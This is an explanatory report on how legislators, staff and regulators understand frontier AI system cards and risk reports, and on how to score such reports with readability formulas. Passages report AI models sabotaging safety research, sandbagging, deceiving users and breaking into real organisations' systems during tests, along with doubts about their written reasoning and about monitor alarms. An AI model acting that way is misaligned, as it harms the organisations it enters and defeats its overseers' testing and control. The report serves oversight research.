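# How well policymakers understand frontier AI risk reports, and how to measure it

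## The reports, their readers and the laws that require them

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Their developers and some governments publish technical documents on the harm these models could do, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or acting against the wishes of the people who run them. A risk report, in the broad sense, is any document in which a developer or government assesses how likely and how severe such harms are.

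Policymakers (elected legislators and their staff, ministers, civil servants and regulators) have to decide what, if anything, to do about the findings. Few of them trained as engineers, and a legislator who misreads a risk report may regulate the wrong thing or fail to regulate something that needs it. How well policymakers understand the reports varies a good deal by document and reader.

### The documents

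A developer publishes a system card when it releases a new model. The card contains the results of the developer's tests, the safeguards it has put in place and the faults that testers found. Cards can be long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, runs to 244 pages, according to *Overview*, an online guide to it. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, runs to 319 pages, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A card can also change after publication. One day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic posted a list of corrections. It removed a quotation that it had credited to the wrong model and revised its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research.

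A report's length matters partly because readers may stop before they reach the unfavourable results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It highlights a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models, found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test its own behaviour. Anthropic published the result, but the researchers judge that it did so quietly and under a reassuring headline. If they are right, a policymaker who reads only the opening pages will get a more favourable impression than the evidence supports. The researchers found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5,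 so the problem is not limited to Anthropic. The case also shows that the results of government testing can reach the public through the developer's own document, in the developer's framing.

Anthropic also publishes a separate series, called Risk Reports, every three to six months. A system card covers the model that the company is releasing. In the first report under its current safety policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, the company instead assessed its activities as a whole, including models that it runs only internally, and considered its safeguards and security as well as what the models can do. The report covers four dangers: an AI model sabotaging the organisation that uses it, runaway automation of research, and two classes of chemical and biological weapons. Its contents list extends to page 102, with one appendix redacted. The five-page executive summary is mostly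 a table that ends in a verdict for each danger, such as "very low but not negligible", which readers may interpret quite differently. By August there was a new edition, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) put at 186 pages.

A frontier AI framework is a policy in which a developer sets out in advance how it will look for catastrophic risks, what test results would trigger extra safeguards, and who decides. It does not report findings. Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy; other companies have a "preparedness framework" or a "frontier safety framework". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, most of which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score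 was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young field may naturally score low against industries with decades of practice, but vague wording was also part of the problem. Companies wrote that they "may consider" drastic steps such as a pause, or would act "as appropriate", and they set thresholds using words like "severe" without any way to measure them. Rewriting a framework in plainer language would not help readers understand commitments that the company had not clearly defined.

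The International AI Safety Report comes from outside the companies. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 30 writers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The UK AI Security Institute supplied part of the secretariat. The report is written for policymakers and describes what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage those risks, but it makes no policy recommendations. Its references start on page 157, but it has a three-page executive summary, and shorter versions are available.

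The United Nations now has its own scientific panel on AI, with 40 members. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's first report, the Preliminary Report, on 1 July. At the release, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." The report has an executive summary and findings in seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights. It is 59 pages long, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. The panel plans a comprehensive report for 2027, and thematic briefs as the technology changes.

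### What the laws require

Developers began publishing cards and frameworks voluntarily. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, made much of the practice compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

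SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which legislators defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

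Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework on ten topics, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions. A system card that contains all this satisfies the rule. Under the statute, the summary of catastrophic risk can therefore appear anywhere in a document of 244 or 319 pages.

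Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including unreleased ones. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The summaries and incident reports sent to the Office are exempt from California's public records law.

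Legislators see only some of this information. From 1 January 2027 the Office must send them a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents, and the Office or the Attorney General may also forward individual incident reports. SB 53 has no matching provision for the internal-use summaries. To learn about a model that a company has built but not released, California legislators will depend largely on what the company chooses to make public.

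Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the text of California's law word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. They report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. From 2028 the office must also write an annual report for the governor, the party leaders in both houses, and the chairs and ranking members of two technology committees.

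The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which have applied since August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The code's safety chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models, a group the European Commission describes as small. The main reader of their reports is a regulator, the EU's AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company gives the office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and include all relevant test results, with at least five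 random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Companies publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks.

None of these texts requires a developer to write its public risk documents so that a non-specialist can understand them. California's legislators came closest in their statement of purpose, where they wrote of the need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks". The operative clauses forbid materially false or misleading statements and require developers to publish "clearly and conspicuously", which governs where a document appears, not how it reads. Both state laws require "a short and plain statement" only when a developer reports a critical safety incident, in a filing that the public has no right to see. In the EU chapter, the commitments on the Model Report and its public summary call for "high-level descriptions"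 but set no standard of plainness. New York's new office could plausibly introduce a plain-language rule without a new act, since it can make rules and consider further publication requirements in the interest of transparency.

### The readers

Legislators vote, question witnesses and answer to constituents, usually on dozens of subjects, and few will open a 244-page card. They more often get a short paper from staff. When SB 53 was before the California Assembly, a committee analysis opened with a synopsis that gave the bill's history and called it a "very light-touch approach".

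Staff therefore do much of the reading that matters. They may have a day or two for a document that a member has only minutes to read, but they often have no more technical training than the member, and they rely in turn on summaries from outside groups. Even competent groups can make mistakes in these summaries. *California's SB 53*, an otherwise clear explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank, presents the casualty-and-damage threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives joined by "or". In the statute, the threshold always applies. An aide who relied on the explainer would conclude that a model evading its developer's control counts as a catastrophic risk even if it could not hurt anyone.

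Ministers make decisions based on advice, and AI is rarely their only concern. Ashwini Vaishnaw, who wrote a foreword to the International AI Safety Report for the Indian government, is minister for railways, for information and broadcasting, and for electronics and information technology. A minister with several portfolios mostly needs to know what a finding changes and how sure the experts are, while civil servants read the rest of the report.

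Regulators cannot delegate the reading in the same way, because they have to judge whether a developer's reasoning holds up. The AI Office seems to lack staff time more than skill. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter praised the Office's technical staff, but warned that they were few and constantly had to meet urgent deadlines. The experts wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. California has given the work to an agency that mainly handles disasters, and New York to one that mainly oversees banks and insurers. Both agencies may need time to build technical expertise.

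### Readability, comprehension and usability

A document can suit such readers in one respect and fail them in another. For example, a sentence in Anthropic's system card for its model Mythos 5.1 begins "Our monitoring did not find any instances of sandbagging" and goes on to list other kinds of misbehaviour. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability.

Readability is an estimate of how hard a text is to read, based on the text alone and usually on the length of its sentences and words. The whole sentence has only 19 words. "Sandbagging" and "hamburger" both have three syllables, so a formula that counts syllables treats them alike.

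Comprehension is what a reader has understood, as shown by answers that someone can mark right or wrong. For example, a question could ask whether Anthropic had established that the model never sandbagged. The right answer is no, because Anthropic's monitoring found no cases but might have missed a model that hid its abilities well. A reader who knows every word can still miss this. Simpler wording, such as "we saw no sign that the model was hiding its abilities", might even make the mistake more common.

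Usability for decisions is how much the document helps a reader do a real task. Suppose a committee aide has to draft a question on sandbagging for a hearing. She needs to know how much of the model's activity was monitored and how often the monitoring would catch sandbagging. If those figures are missing or appear 200 pages later, she may fully understand the report's statement about sandbagging and still be able to ask only whether the company is sure of it.

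## What is known about how well officials understand AI risk

Nobody appears to have published a test in which legislators read a frontier AI risk report and then answered questions about it. The available evidence is indirect. Pollsters have tested some legislators on probability and asked officials how informed they feel about AI. People who brief legislators have described what they noticed, and a few members of Congress have written detailed letters to AI companies. Most of this evidence concerns what officials know before they open a report. How well they understand the report could also depend on its writing, which could make up for a good deal of missing background or confuse a specialist.

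### A probability question for members of parliament

The best test of legislators is about basic probability, not AI. In late 2011, the polling firm Ipsos MORI asked 97 members of the UK House of Commons in person: if you spin a coin twice, what is the probability of getting two heads? The MPs could choose from five percentages, give another answer or say that they did not know. The two spins are independent, so the answer is ½ × ½, or 25%. Only 40% of the MPs got it right, according to *Behind the numbers*, an article by Masters for the Royal Statistical Society. Ten years later, the Society commissioned another firm, Savanta ComRes, to ask 101 MPs almost the same question online, and 52% answered correctly.

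Some of that rise may be luck. Each sample was about 15% of the House, and Masters gives a plausible range of 30% to 51% for the first result and 41% to 61% for the second. The change could be anything from a one-point fall to a 24-point rise, though Masters thinks a real improvement likely. The conditions also differed. The second firm specified "a fair coin", and an MP who answers online can look something up or ask an aide. The most common wrong answer in both rounds was 50%, which 45% of MPs gave in 2011 and 32% in the later survey, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*. The public did worse than either group of MPs, with one in four of 2,001 UK adults getting the coin question right in the Royal Statistical Society's *Heads or tails?* (2022).

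The second survey also included a harder question, closer to what readers of a risk report have to do. A virus test has a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, meaning that one in every 1,000 uninfected people tests positive. If you test positive, what is the probability that you have the virus?

The test's false-positive rate alone is not enough to work out how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the virus. Only 16% of MPs chose the correct answer, "not enough information to know". Suppose the test catches every infection and wrongly flags one in 1,000 uninfected people. If one person in ten has the virus, then out of 10,000 people the test will flag 1,000 who are infected and nine who are not, so a positive result is right about 99% of the time. If only one person in 10,000 has it, the test will flag one infected person and about ten others, so a positive result is right about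 9% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a system that monitors an AI model and raises an alarm when the model seems to misbehave. How worried to be about an alarm depends on how often the model misbehaves, as well as on the monitor's error rate.

Masters concedes that a few short questions cannot measure statistical thinking well, and an MP who fails the coin question could still follow a report that gives the calculated results. But if readers have to combine two probabilities themselves, many will probably not be able to follow the report.

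### How informed officials feel

Surveys about AI have mostly asked officials to rate their own knowledge. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials, drew random samples of people elected to run counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It obtained 524 complete responses in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 from a new sample in 2023. It asked officials whether they would feel "adequately informed" if they had to make decisions about AI at the time. Slightly more than half said no (52% in the paper's summary, 54% in its results section), and 30% said yes.

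These officials run towns and counties, and 57% of them thought their government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, so many had little reason to study it. Hatz and colleagues warn that the officials who took part may differ from those who didn't, and that the results may not hold for state or federal policymakers. The answers are also more than three years old.

Results were similar for national legislators at about the same time. YouGov surveyed 108 UK MPs in May 2023 for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, while 44% felt optimistic about it.

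Self-ratings like these are weak evidence of what people know. The 2011 coin survey shows why. About 75% of the MPs said that they felt confident with numbers, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What is the chance of an MP being wrong?*, yet 60% failed to give the right answer. Even if every MP who lacked confidence was among those who failed, at least 35% of the sample must have been both confident and wrong. (A proper check of calibration would compare confidence and accuracy answer by answer.)

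Officials can also underrate their own understanding. Someone who has read three system cards may feel less informed than someone who has read none, because she has learned how much the developers themselves do not know. What counts as "adequately informed" also depends on the decision the official has in mind, since choosing a chatbot for the permit office takes less knowledge than judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

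More recent polling has focused on attitudes and use. In March 2026, 40 members of the Ohio General Assembly, which has 132 seats, answered an anonymous poll reported in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Most said they used AI in their legislative work, and 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more. The sample is too small to divide by party. The published percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case the 7% of Democrats who wanted states to regulate AI would be one person. Being undecided does not show ignorance, since a well-informed legislator might have good reasons for it.

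Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) reported in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* that some critics think politicians cannot grasp how fast AI is changing unless they use it. If the critics are right, this is a problem for the US Senate, whose members are allowed to use only the most basic AI tools, according to KLCC's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026). Using AI probably helps people believe that the models are capable, but it seems less likely to help them understand a risk report, which is largely about behaviour that ordinary users never see.

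### What people who brief legislators have noticed

The most detailed insider account is from the UK, by Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimated that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she had met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. Their staff knew slightly more. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

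By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to staff alone. The misunderstandings she describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* are more useful than the percentages, because they are specific enough to test. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Some people thought that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. Many were surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to. A reader who believes that engineers program this behavior will misread much of a system card, because he will take each reported deception for a bug that someone could find and delete.

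García Martínez did not test anyone, and the people she met had agreed to a meeting with a campaign group. She also treats a public stance as a sign that a parliamentarian understands the issue, which is doubtful because a stance shows agreement rather than understanding. About one in three of the lawmakers in the earlier account went on to support ControlAI's campaign statement. A parliamentarian could sign it after a persuasive 45-minute meeting without being able to explain the argument, and another could understand the argument perfectly and refuse because she thinks it is wrong.

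Accounts from Washington are similar but more scattered. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who met a member of the House of Representatives who did not know that people cannot simply read how a large language model works. The same advocate met the director of a district office who wanted help explaining what a data centre is. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides increasingly come to him whose only instruction is that the boss "wants to do something on AI". Hammond's think tank trains congressional staff in AI policy, so, like ControlAI, it has some interest in the gap looking large. Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia, has less to gain from criticising his colleagues. Early in 2026 he guessed that "maybe 25" of about 430 House members were following AI policy seriously,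 according to MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*. His guess was about attention more than knowledge, and he attributed the low number to members' lack of technical backgrounds.

The questions members of Congress ask give some idea of what they have understood. In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. AP reported that many members worried about such disclosures. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Others raised fake pornographic images, federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and whether a model might refuse to let the military use lethal force. None of the questions AP reported was about a specific test result or safeguard. The short time each member had to raise a concern may explain this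 as much as what the members had read.

### The Casar letters

The closest reading of a company's risk disclosures by members of Congress is in a set of letters from the summer of 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 other House members sent Anthropic a letter with 17 numbered questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

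Question 16 is the most impressive. Anthropic had classed the incidents as operational failures and failures of the "harness", the software that runs a model during a test. It did not class them as alignment failures, in which the fault lies in the model's own aims or judgement. It said this was because the models had believed the internet access was simulated. As far as the members could tell, the only published evidence for that belief was the reasoning the models wrote out while they worked. The members cited Anthropic's own earlier research, which had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had checked the belief in any other way, such as by examining the models' internal activity or re-running the tests under changed conditions.

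Whoever wrote that question had worked out what kind of evidence the company's conclusion rested on and knew of a separate paper that cast doubt on it. Someone who reads a report this carefully would make few of the comprehension errors described above.

Other questions were about matters a company can easily leave out. The members asked whether the models were "helpful-only" versions, which developers train without the usual refusals. They asked how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment, and which internal systems would let a model influence the training or testing of its successor.

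Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September, this time alone, that the company had not fully answered most of the questions. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and Casar wanted to know which models, dates and types of test they covered. Without those details, an outsider cannot judge whether three incidents is the full count. He also noted that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments on what the models believed but had shared little about the results.

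OpenAI had suffered a larger incident, in which its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It had let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. In a companion letter, Casar (2026) identified the limits of that investigation. The investigators had six days of supervised access, could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Casar also asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, when it had done so, and who had decided, which are the kind of questions that frontier AI frameworks ought to make possible.

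The letters are much weaker evidence about what members of Congress understand. Staff usually draft such letters, sometimes with outside help, and these do not name their drafters. Casar was a labor organizer and sits on the committees for education and labor and for oversight, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). He may well have mastered the technical points, but a reader cannot tell from the letters. The day the first Anthropic letter was sent, 29 members sent a letter to OpenAI, and The Next Web found a complaint in it almost identical in wording to one in the Anthropic letter. Question 13 to Anthropic refers to "this forthcoming model," but the letter has not mentioned one, so the phrase looks like a leftover from another draft.

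Signing a letter is even weaker evidence of understanding than writing one. The 22 members who signed the Anthropic letter are a self-selected group of about 5% of the House. One of them, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, had raised AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effects on the climate at the April roundtable. Neither those remarks nor the August letter shows whether she knew anything about the reliability of models' written reasoning. Some congressional text may also come from AI rather than staff. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* reports that in June 2026 a summary of an amendment reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it, and that the amendment's sponsor said "most staff" use AI.

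The letters show that a determined office can find the weak points in a company's account within two weeks of publication. But the incident disclosures were far shorter than a 319-page system card, and they concerned a scandal. It is unclear whether any office would give a routine report the same attention.

### Members with technical backgrounds

A few members could probably read a system card without help. Beyer enrolled at George Mason University in his seventies to pursue a master's degree in machine learning. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, studied engineering at Caltech, earned a master's degree in artificial intelligence at UCLA and founded a video game company. Colleagues seek him out with questions about AI, according to TRT World's *US Congressman goes to school to study AI, returns worried and anxious*. In June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released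 a nearly 270-page draft framework for governing frontier models.

All three signed a letter to House leaders in September, along with seven colleagues from both parties. The ten wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Their concern is valid for risk reports in general, since a reader who understands every page may not learn about an incident the company left out. In June, another bipartisan group had questioned the executive branch about its restrictions on Anthropic's latest models. Its members recognised that the government seemed to be applying export controls to AI in a significant new way, according to Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (2026).

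Obernolte thinks his colleagues can handle the subject. He said he was "very pleasantly impressed" by how seriously they took their duty to understand AI, and pointed out that they already vote on complicated financial, medical and scientific matters. He suggested that the rules for Medicaid are at least as complicated as computers. On this view, it matters little that most members could not explain sandbagging, as long as they can consult someone who can.

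This defence is reasonable, and legislatures handle most technical subjects this way, but it depends on members having good advisers and recognising them. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants it to reverse that decision. Transformer reports that briefings sponsored by AI companies now fill much of the gap. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that legislators need someone to help them "understand what they're not being told". A member who relies on a company's briefing about its own risk report has no such help, however clearly the company explains itself. Because members rely on others to interpret these reports, a test of elected members alone would miss much of how Congress reads them. It would also have to include the aides who summarise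 the reports, and check how much of the original reaches the member.

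## Scoring the text with readability formulas

A readability formula turns counts of words, sentences and syllables into a single score. Anyone with a copy of a risk report can score it in minutes, without recruiting readers to test it. Rudolf Flesch published the best-known formula in 1948, and researchers still apply it to documents written for governments.

### How the formulas work

The Flesch Reading Ease score is

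206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means an easier text. *A BERT-based Empirical Study of Privacy Policies' Compliance with GDPR* (2024) lists 60 to 70 as suitable for US pupils in seventh or eighth grade (aged about 12 to 14), 30 to 50 as difficult, and anything under 30 as suitable for college graduates. A dense enough passage will score below zero, although people usually describe the scale as running from 0 to 100.

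The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which researchers derived for the US Navy in 1975, uses the same two averages to estimate a US school grade:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Grade 12 is the last year of high school, so grade 14 means about two years of college.

Suppose a passage has 100 words, 4 sentences and 170 syllables. It averages 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word. Its reading ease is 206.835 − 25.375 − 143.82, or 37.6, and its grade is 9.75 + 20.06 − 15.59, or 14.2, which is college level. An editor then splits the same 100 words into 8 sentences by replacing commas with full stops. The average sentence falls to 12.5 words, the reading ease rises to 50.3 and the grade drops to 9.3, the start of high school, although the ideas are no simpler.

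That edit would satisfy at least one law. Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45 on the Flesch test, according to *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018), which found that the average website privacy policy scored 39.83 and would fail. The passage above fails with 4 sentences and passes with 8. A legislature that added a minimum score to a law like California's SB 53 would encourage developers to make the same edit.

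SMOG, another common formula, uses only the number of sentences and the number of words with three or more syllables, so a six-syllable word counts the same as a three-syllable one. It scales the count of these long words to 30 sentences, takes the square root and adds 3. If 20 of the 100 words in the example are long, the grade is 3 + √(20 × 30 ÷ 4), or 15.2, and the editor's full stops lower it to 11.7.

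### Scoring a risk report

The first step is to clean the text, because software counts everything in a file, including what a person would skip. This means removing tables, figures, captions, page numbers, footnotes and reference lists, and replacing each model name with "the model". A reader learns the name "Claude Opus 4.6" once, but the program counts its syllables every time. Some programs also treat the point in "4.6", or those in abbreviations such as "e.g.", as the end of a sentence. Technical terms such as "sandbagging" should stay, because readers have to cope with them.

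The scorer needs a rule for counting sentences in lists. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, treated every list item as a sentence and added a full stop where one was missing. This is reasonable, but it shortens the average sentence, so a report full of bullet points will look easier than one that makes the same points in paragraphs. The scorer should report the rule and apply it to every text in the comparison.

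Removing tables can also remove the most important text. A table fills most of the executive summary of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and one of its cells defines sabotage in a single 59-word sentence. Without the table, the summary has only an introductory line and a two-sentence verdict. It would be better to score the cells that contain whole sentences separately and report that result next to the main one.

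A single average for a report of 100 or 300 pages is not much use either, since few policymakers read all of it. The scorer should sample the parts they are most likely to need: the executive summary, the description and overall assessment of each danger, and the limitations. These are easy to find in Anthropic's report, where each of the four chapters on particular dangers has sections headed "Threat model" and "Overall assessment of risk". The scorer should also sample one technical section at random, to show how difficult the text is that a regulator would have to read. About 200 words from each part, in whole sentences, is a sensible minimum for the Flesch formulas, while SMOG works best with 30 sentences. The scorer should choose the passages before scoring any of them and publish every score.

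The result then needs a benchmark, meaning a text for similar readers on a similarly technical subject. For a company's risk report, the executive summary of the International AI Safety Report would be a fair choice, but a newspaper story would not. Both texts should be scored with the same program, because small differences in how software processes text can change the scores. *CANVAS* (2026), a study of AI-written captions for artworks, rescored 150 texts with its archived script and found that 18 scores changed, one by 6.72 points, because of how the software handled apostrophes.

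The conclusion of Anthropic's executive summary is short enough for a reader to count its words by hand. It begins "We currently believe that risks are low" and then says that the company's work passes a cost-benefit test for society.

| | Words | Syllables |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 17 | 26 |
| Second sentence | 35 | 66 |
| Total | 52 | 92 |

The passage averages 26 words per sentence and 1.77 syllables per word, for a reading ease of 30.8 and a grade of 15.4. Counting "cost-benefit" as two words instead of one raises the reading ease from 30.8 to 33.1, and counting "AI" as one syllable instead of two raises it from 30.8 to 32.4. Such small choices affect the score because the passage has only two sentences, and *CANVAS* warns against assigning grade levels to texts this short.

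Scores also vary widely within a report. On the next page, the paragraph that explains the threat of sabotage has 87 words, 2 sentences and 176 syllables. It scores −8.5, with a grade of 25.2. The first sentence has 55 words, with an aside about critical code in the middle and a list of three kinds of harm at the end. An editor could split it up without losing any of its meaning.

### The dispute over climate summaries

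The most thorough use of these formulas on documents for policymakers comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes long assessments, each with a summary for policymakers. Scientists draft the summary, governments comment in writing, and their delegates then meet the scientists and approve the text sentence by sentence.

*Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage* (Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues, 2016) scored 20 of these summaries from 1990 to 2014. It also scored about 1,000 articles that mentioned the IPCC around the launches of its reports, from the news and editorial pages of *Nature* and *Science*, four quality newspapers and three tabloids. The summaries had an average score of 20 and the tabloid articles 50, with the other publications in between. The 2014 summary on cutting emissions had the lowest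 score, 6.7. The first climate science summary, from 1990, had an easier introduction that explained the issue and scored 44.1. Barkemeyer and colleagues found no such introduction in later summaries.

The tabloid average is a poor target for anyone writing about risk. More readable texts in the sample tended to be more pessimistic, though only weakly (the correlation between readability and optimism was −0.17). A passage from *The Sun* that scored 55.6 opened with the claim that billions of people faced death.

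Barkemeyer and colleagues compared the drafts sent to governments with the approved versions of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments. The readability score fell in five of the eight, with the largest drop, 5.3 points, in the 2014 emissions summary. A newsletter that covers climate negotiations had described the meetings as tense in those five cases and cooperative in the other three. The pattern is suggestive, but five falls out of eight is weak evidence that approval makes summaries harder to read. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, at least five of the eight scores would fall 36% of the time. The average scores before and after approval also did not differ significantly.

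*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) analysed the same eight summaries and reached a more favourable view. The text grew by 17% to 53% between the government draft and the final version, and the Flesch score rose in four of the eight. The two studies disagree about whether the score rose for three of the summaries.

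Mach and colleagues attribute the contrast to how they cleaned the text. They removed everything associated with figures and tables, which they say the earlier study had included for some versions but not others. They also removed references to chapters of the full report. These references are mostly numbers and punctuation, which a program may count as words or sentence endings. If a draft and a final version contain different amounts of this material, their scores can differ even if the prose is the same.

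The choice of benchmark explains much of the remaining disagreement. Mach and colleagues compared the IPCC summaries with summaries of World Bank climate reports and of the US National Climate Assessment, which scientists had written with help from professional editors. On the Flesch scale, half of the IPCC summaries scored about as well as these and the other half notably worse. None of the texts scored much above 35, so even the professionally edited ones are hard to read by this measure. Comparing the summaries with documents of their kind is a fairer test of whether the writers did their job badly than comparing them with journalism, which Barkemeyer and colleagues showed is easier to read.

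Mach and colleagues also used Coh-Metrix, a program that separately measures several features of a text, including how far sentences share words and ideas, how often connecting words such as "because" link them, and how concrete the vocabulary is. Most summaries became more cohesive on their way to approval. But seven of the eight used substantially more abstract wording than the edited benchmarks, a finding that is more useful to an editor than a readability score of 20.

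Neither study isolates the effect of the approval meeting, because scientists also revise the draft before the meeting, after governments comment in writing. Mach and colleagues traced every change in one summary on the impacts of climate change and found that 598 of 886 came before the meeting. The changes made at the meeting were more often about policy relevance or extra examples, and less often about clarity, than the earlier ones. According to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, one of the researchers, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote the summary. His team's familiarity with the text helped them judge the purpose of each change, but they were partly assessing their own work.

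In *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, a lead author on the IPCC's health chapter says that writers may avoid clear statements after several rounds of critical review comments. A readability formula might not detect this, since a vague sentence can be short. It also would not detect deletions, such as when the section on international cooperation in the 2014 emissions summary shrank from 677 words to 233 after delegates failed to agree. Gabriel Chan, who worked on that assessment, told Inside Climate News that the study by Mach and colleagues did not check how well the summaries represent the full reports.

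A developer could easily compare the drafts of a risk report in the same way to see whether legal and security review had made it harder to read, but outsiders normally see only the final version.

### Published scores for AI documents

Nobody appears to have published a readability score for a system card, a frontier AI framework or a risk report. Researchers have graded such documents on other qualities, but a document could do well on those and still be very hard to read. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scores model documentation for completeness, and Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks on risk management.

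The closest government documents with published readability scores are the statements that Australian agencies issue about their own use of AI. Official rules require these statements to use "clear, plain language", but Pan and colleagues collected 101 of them and found a median grade of 14.16, almost the same as for a set of mobile app privacy policies. The statements scored as hard to read even though they were short, with a median length of 498 words.

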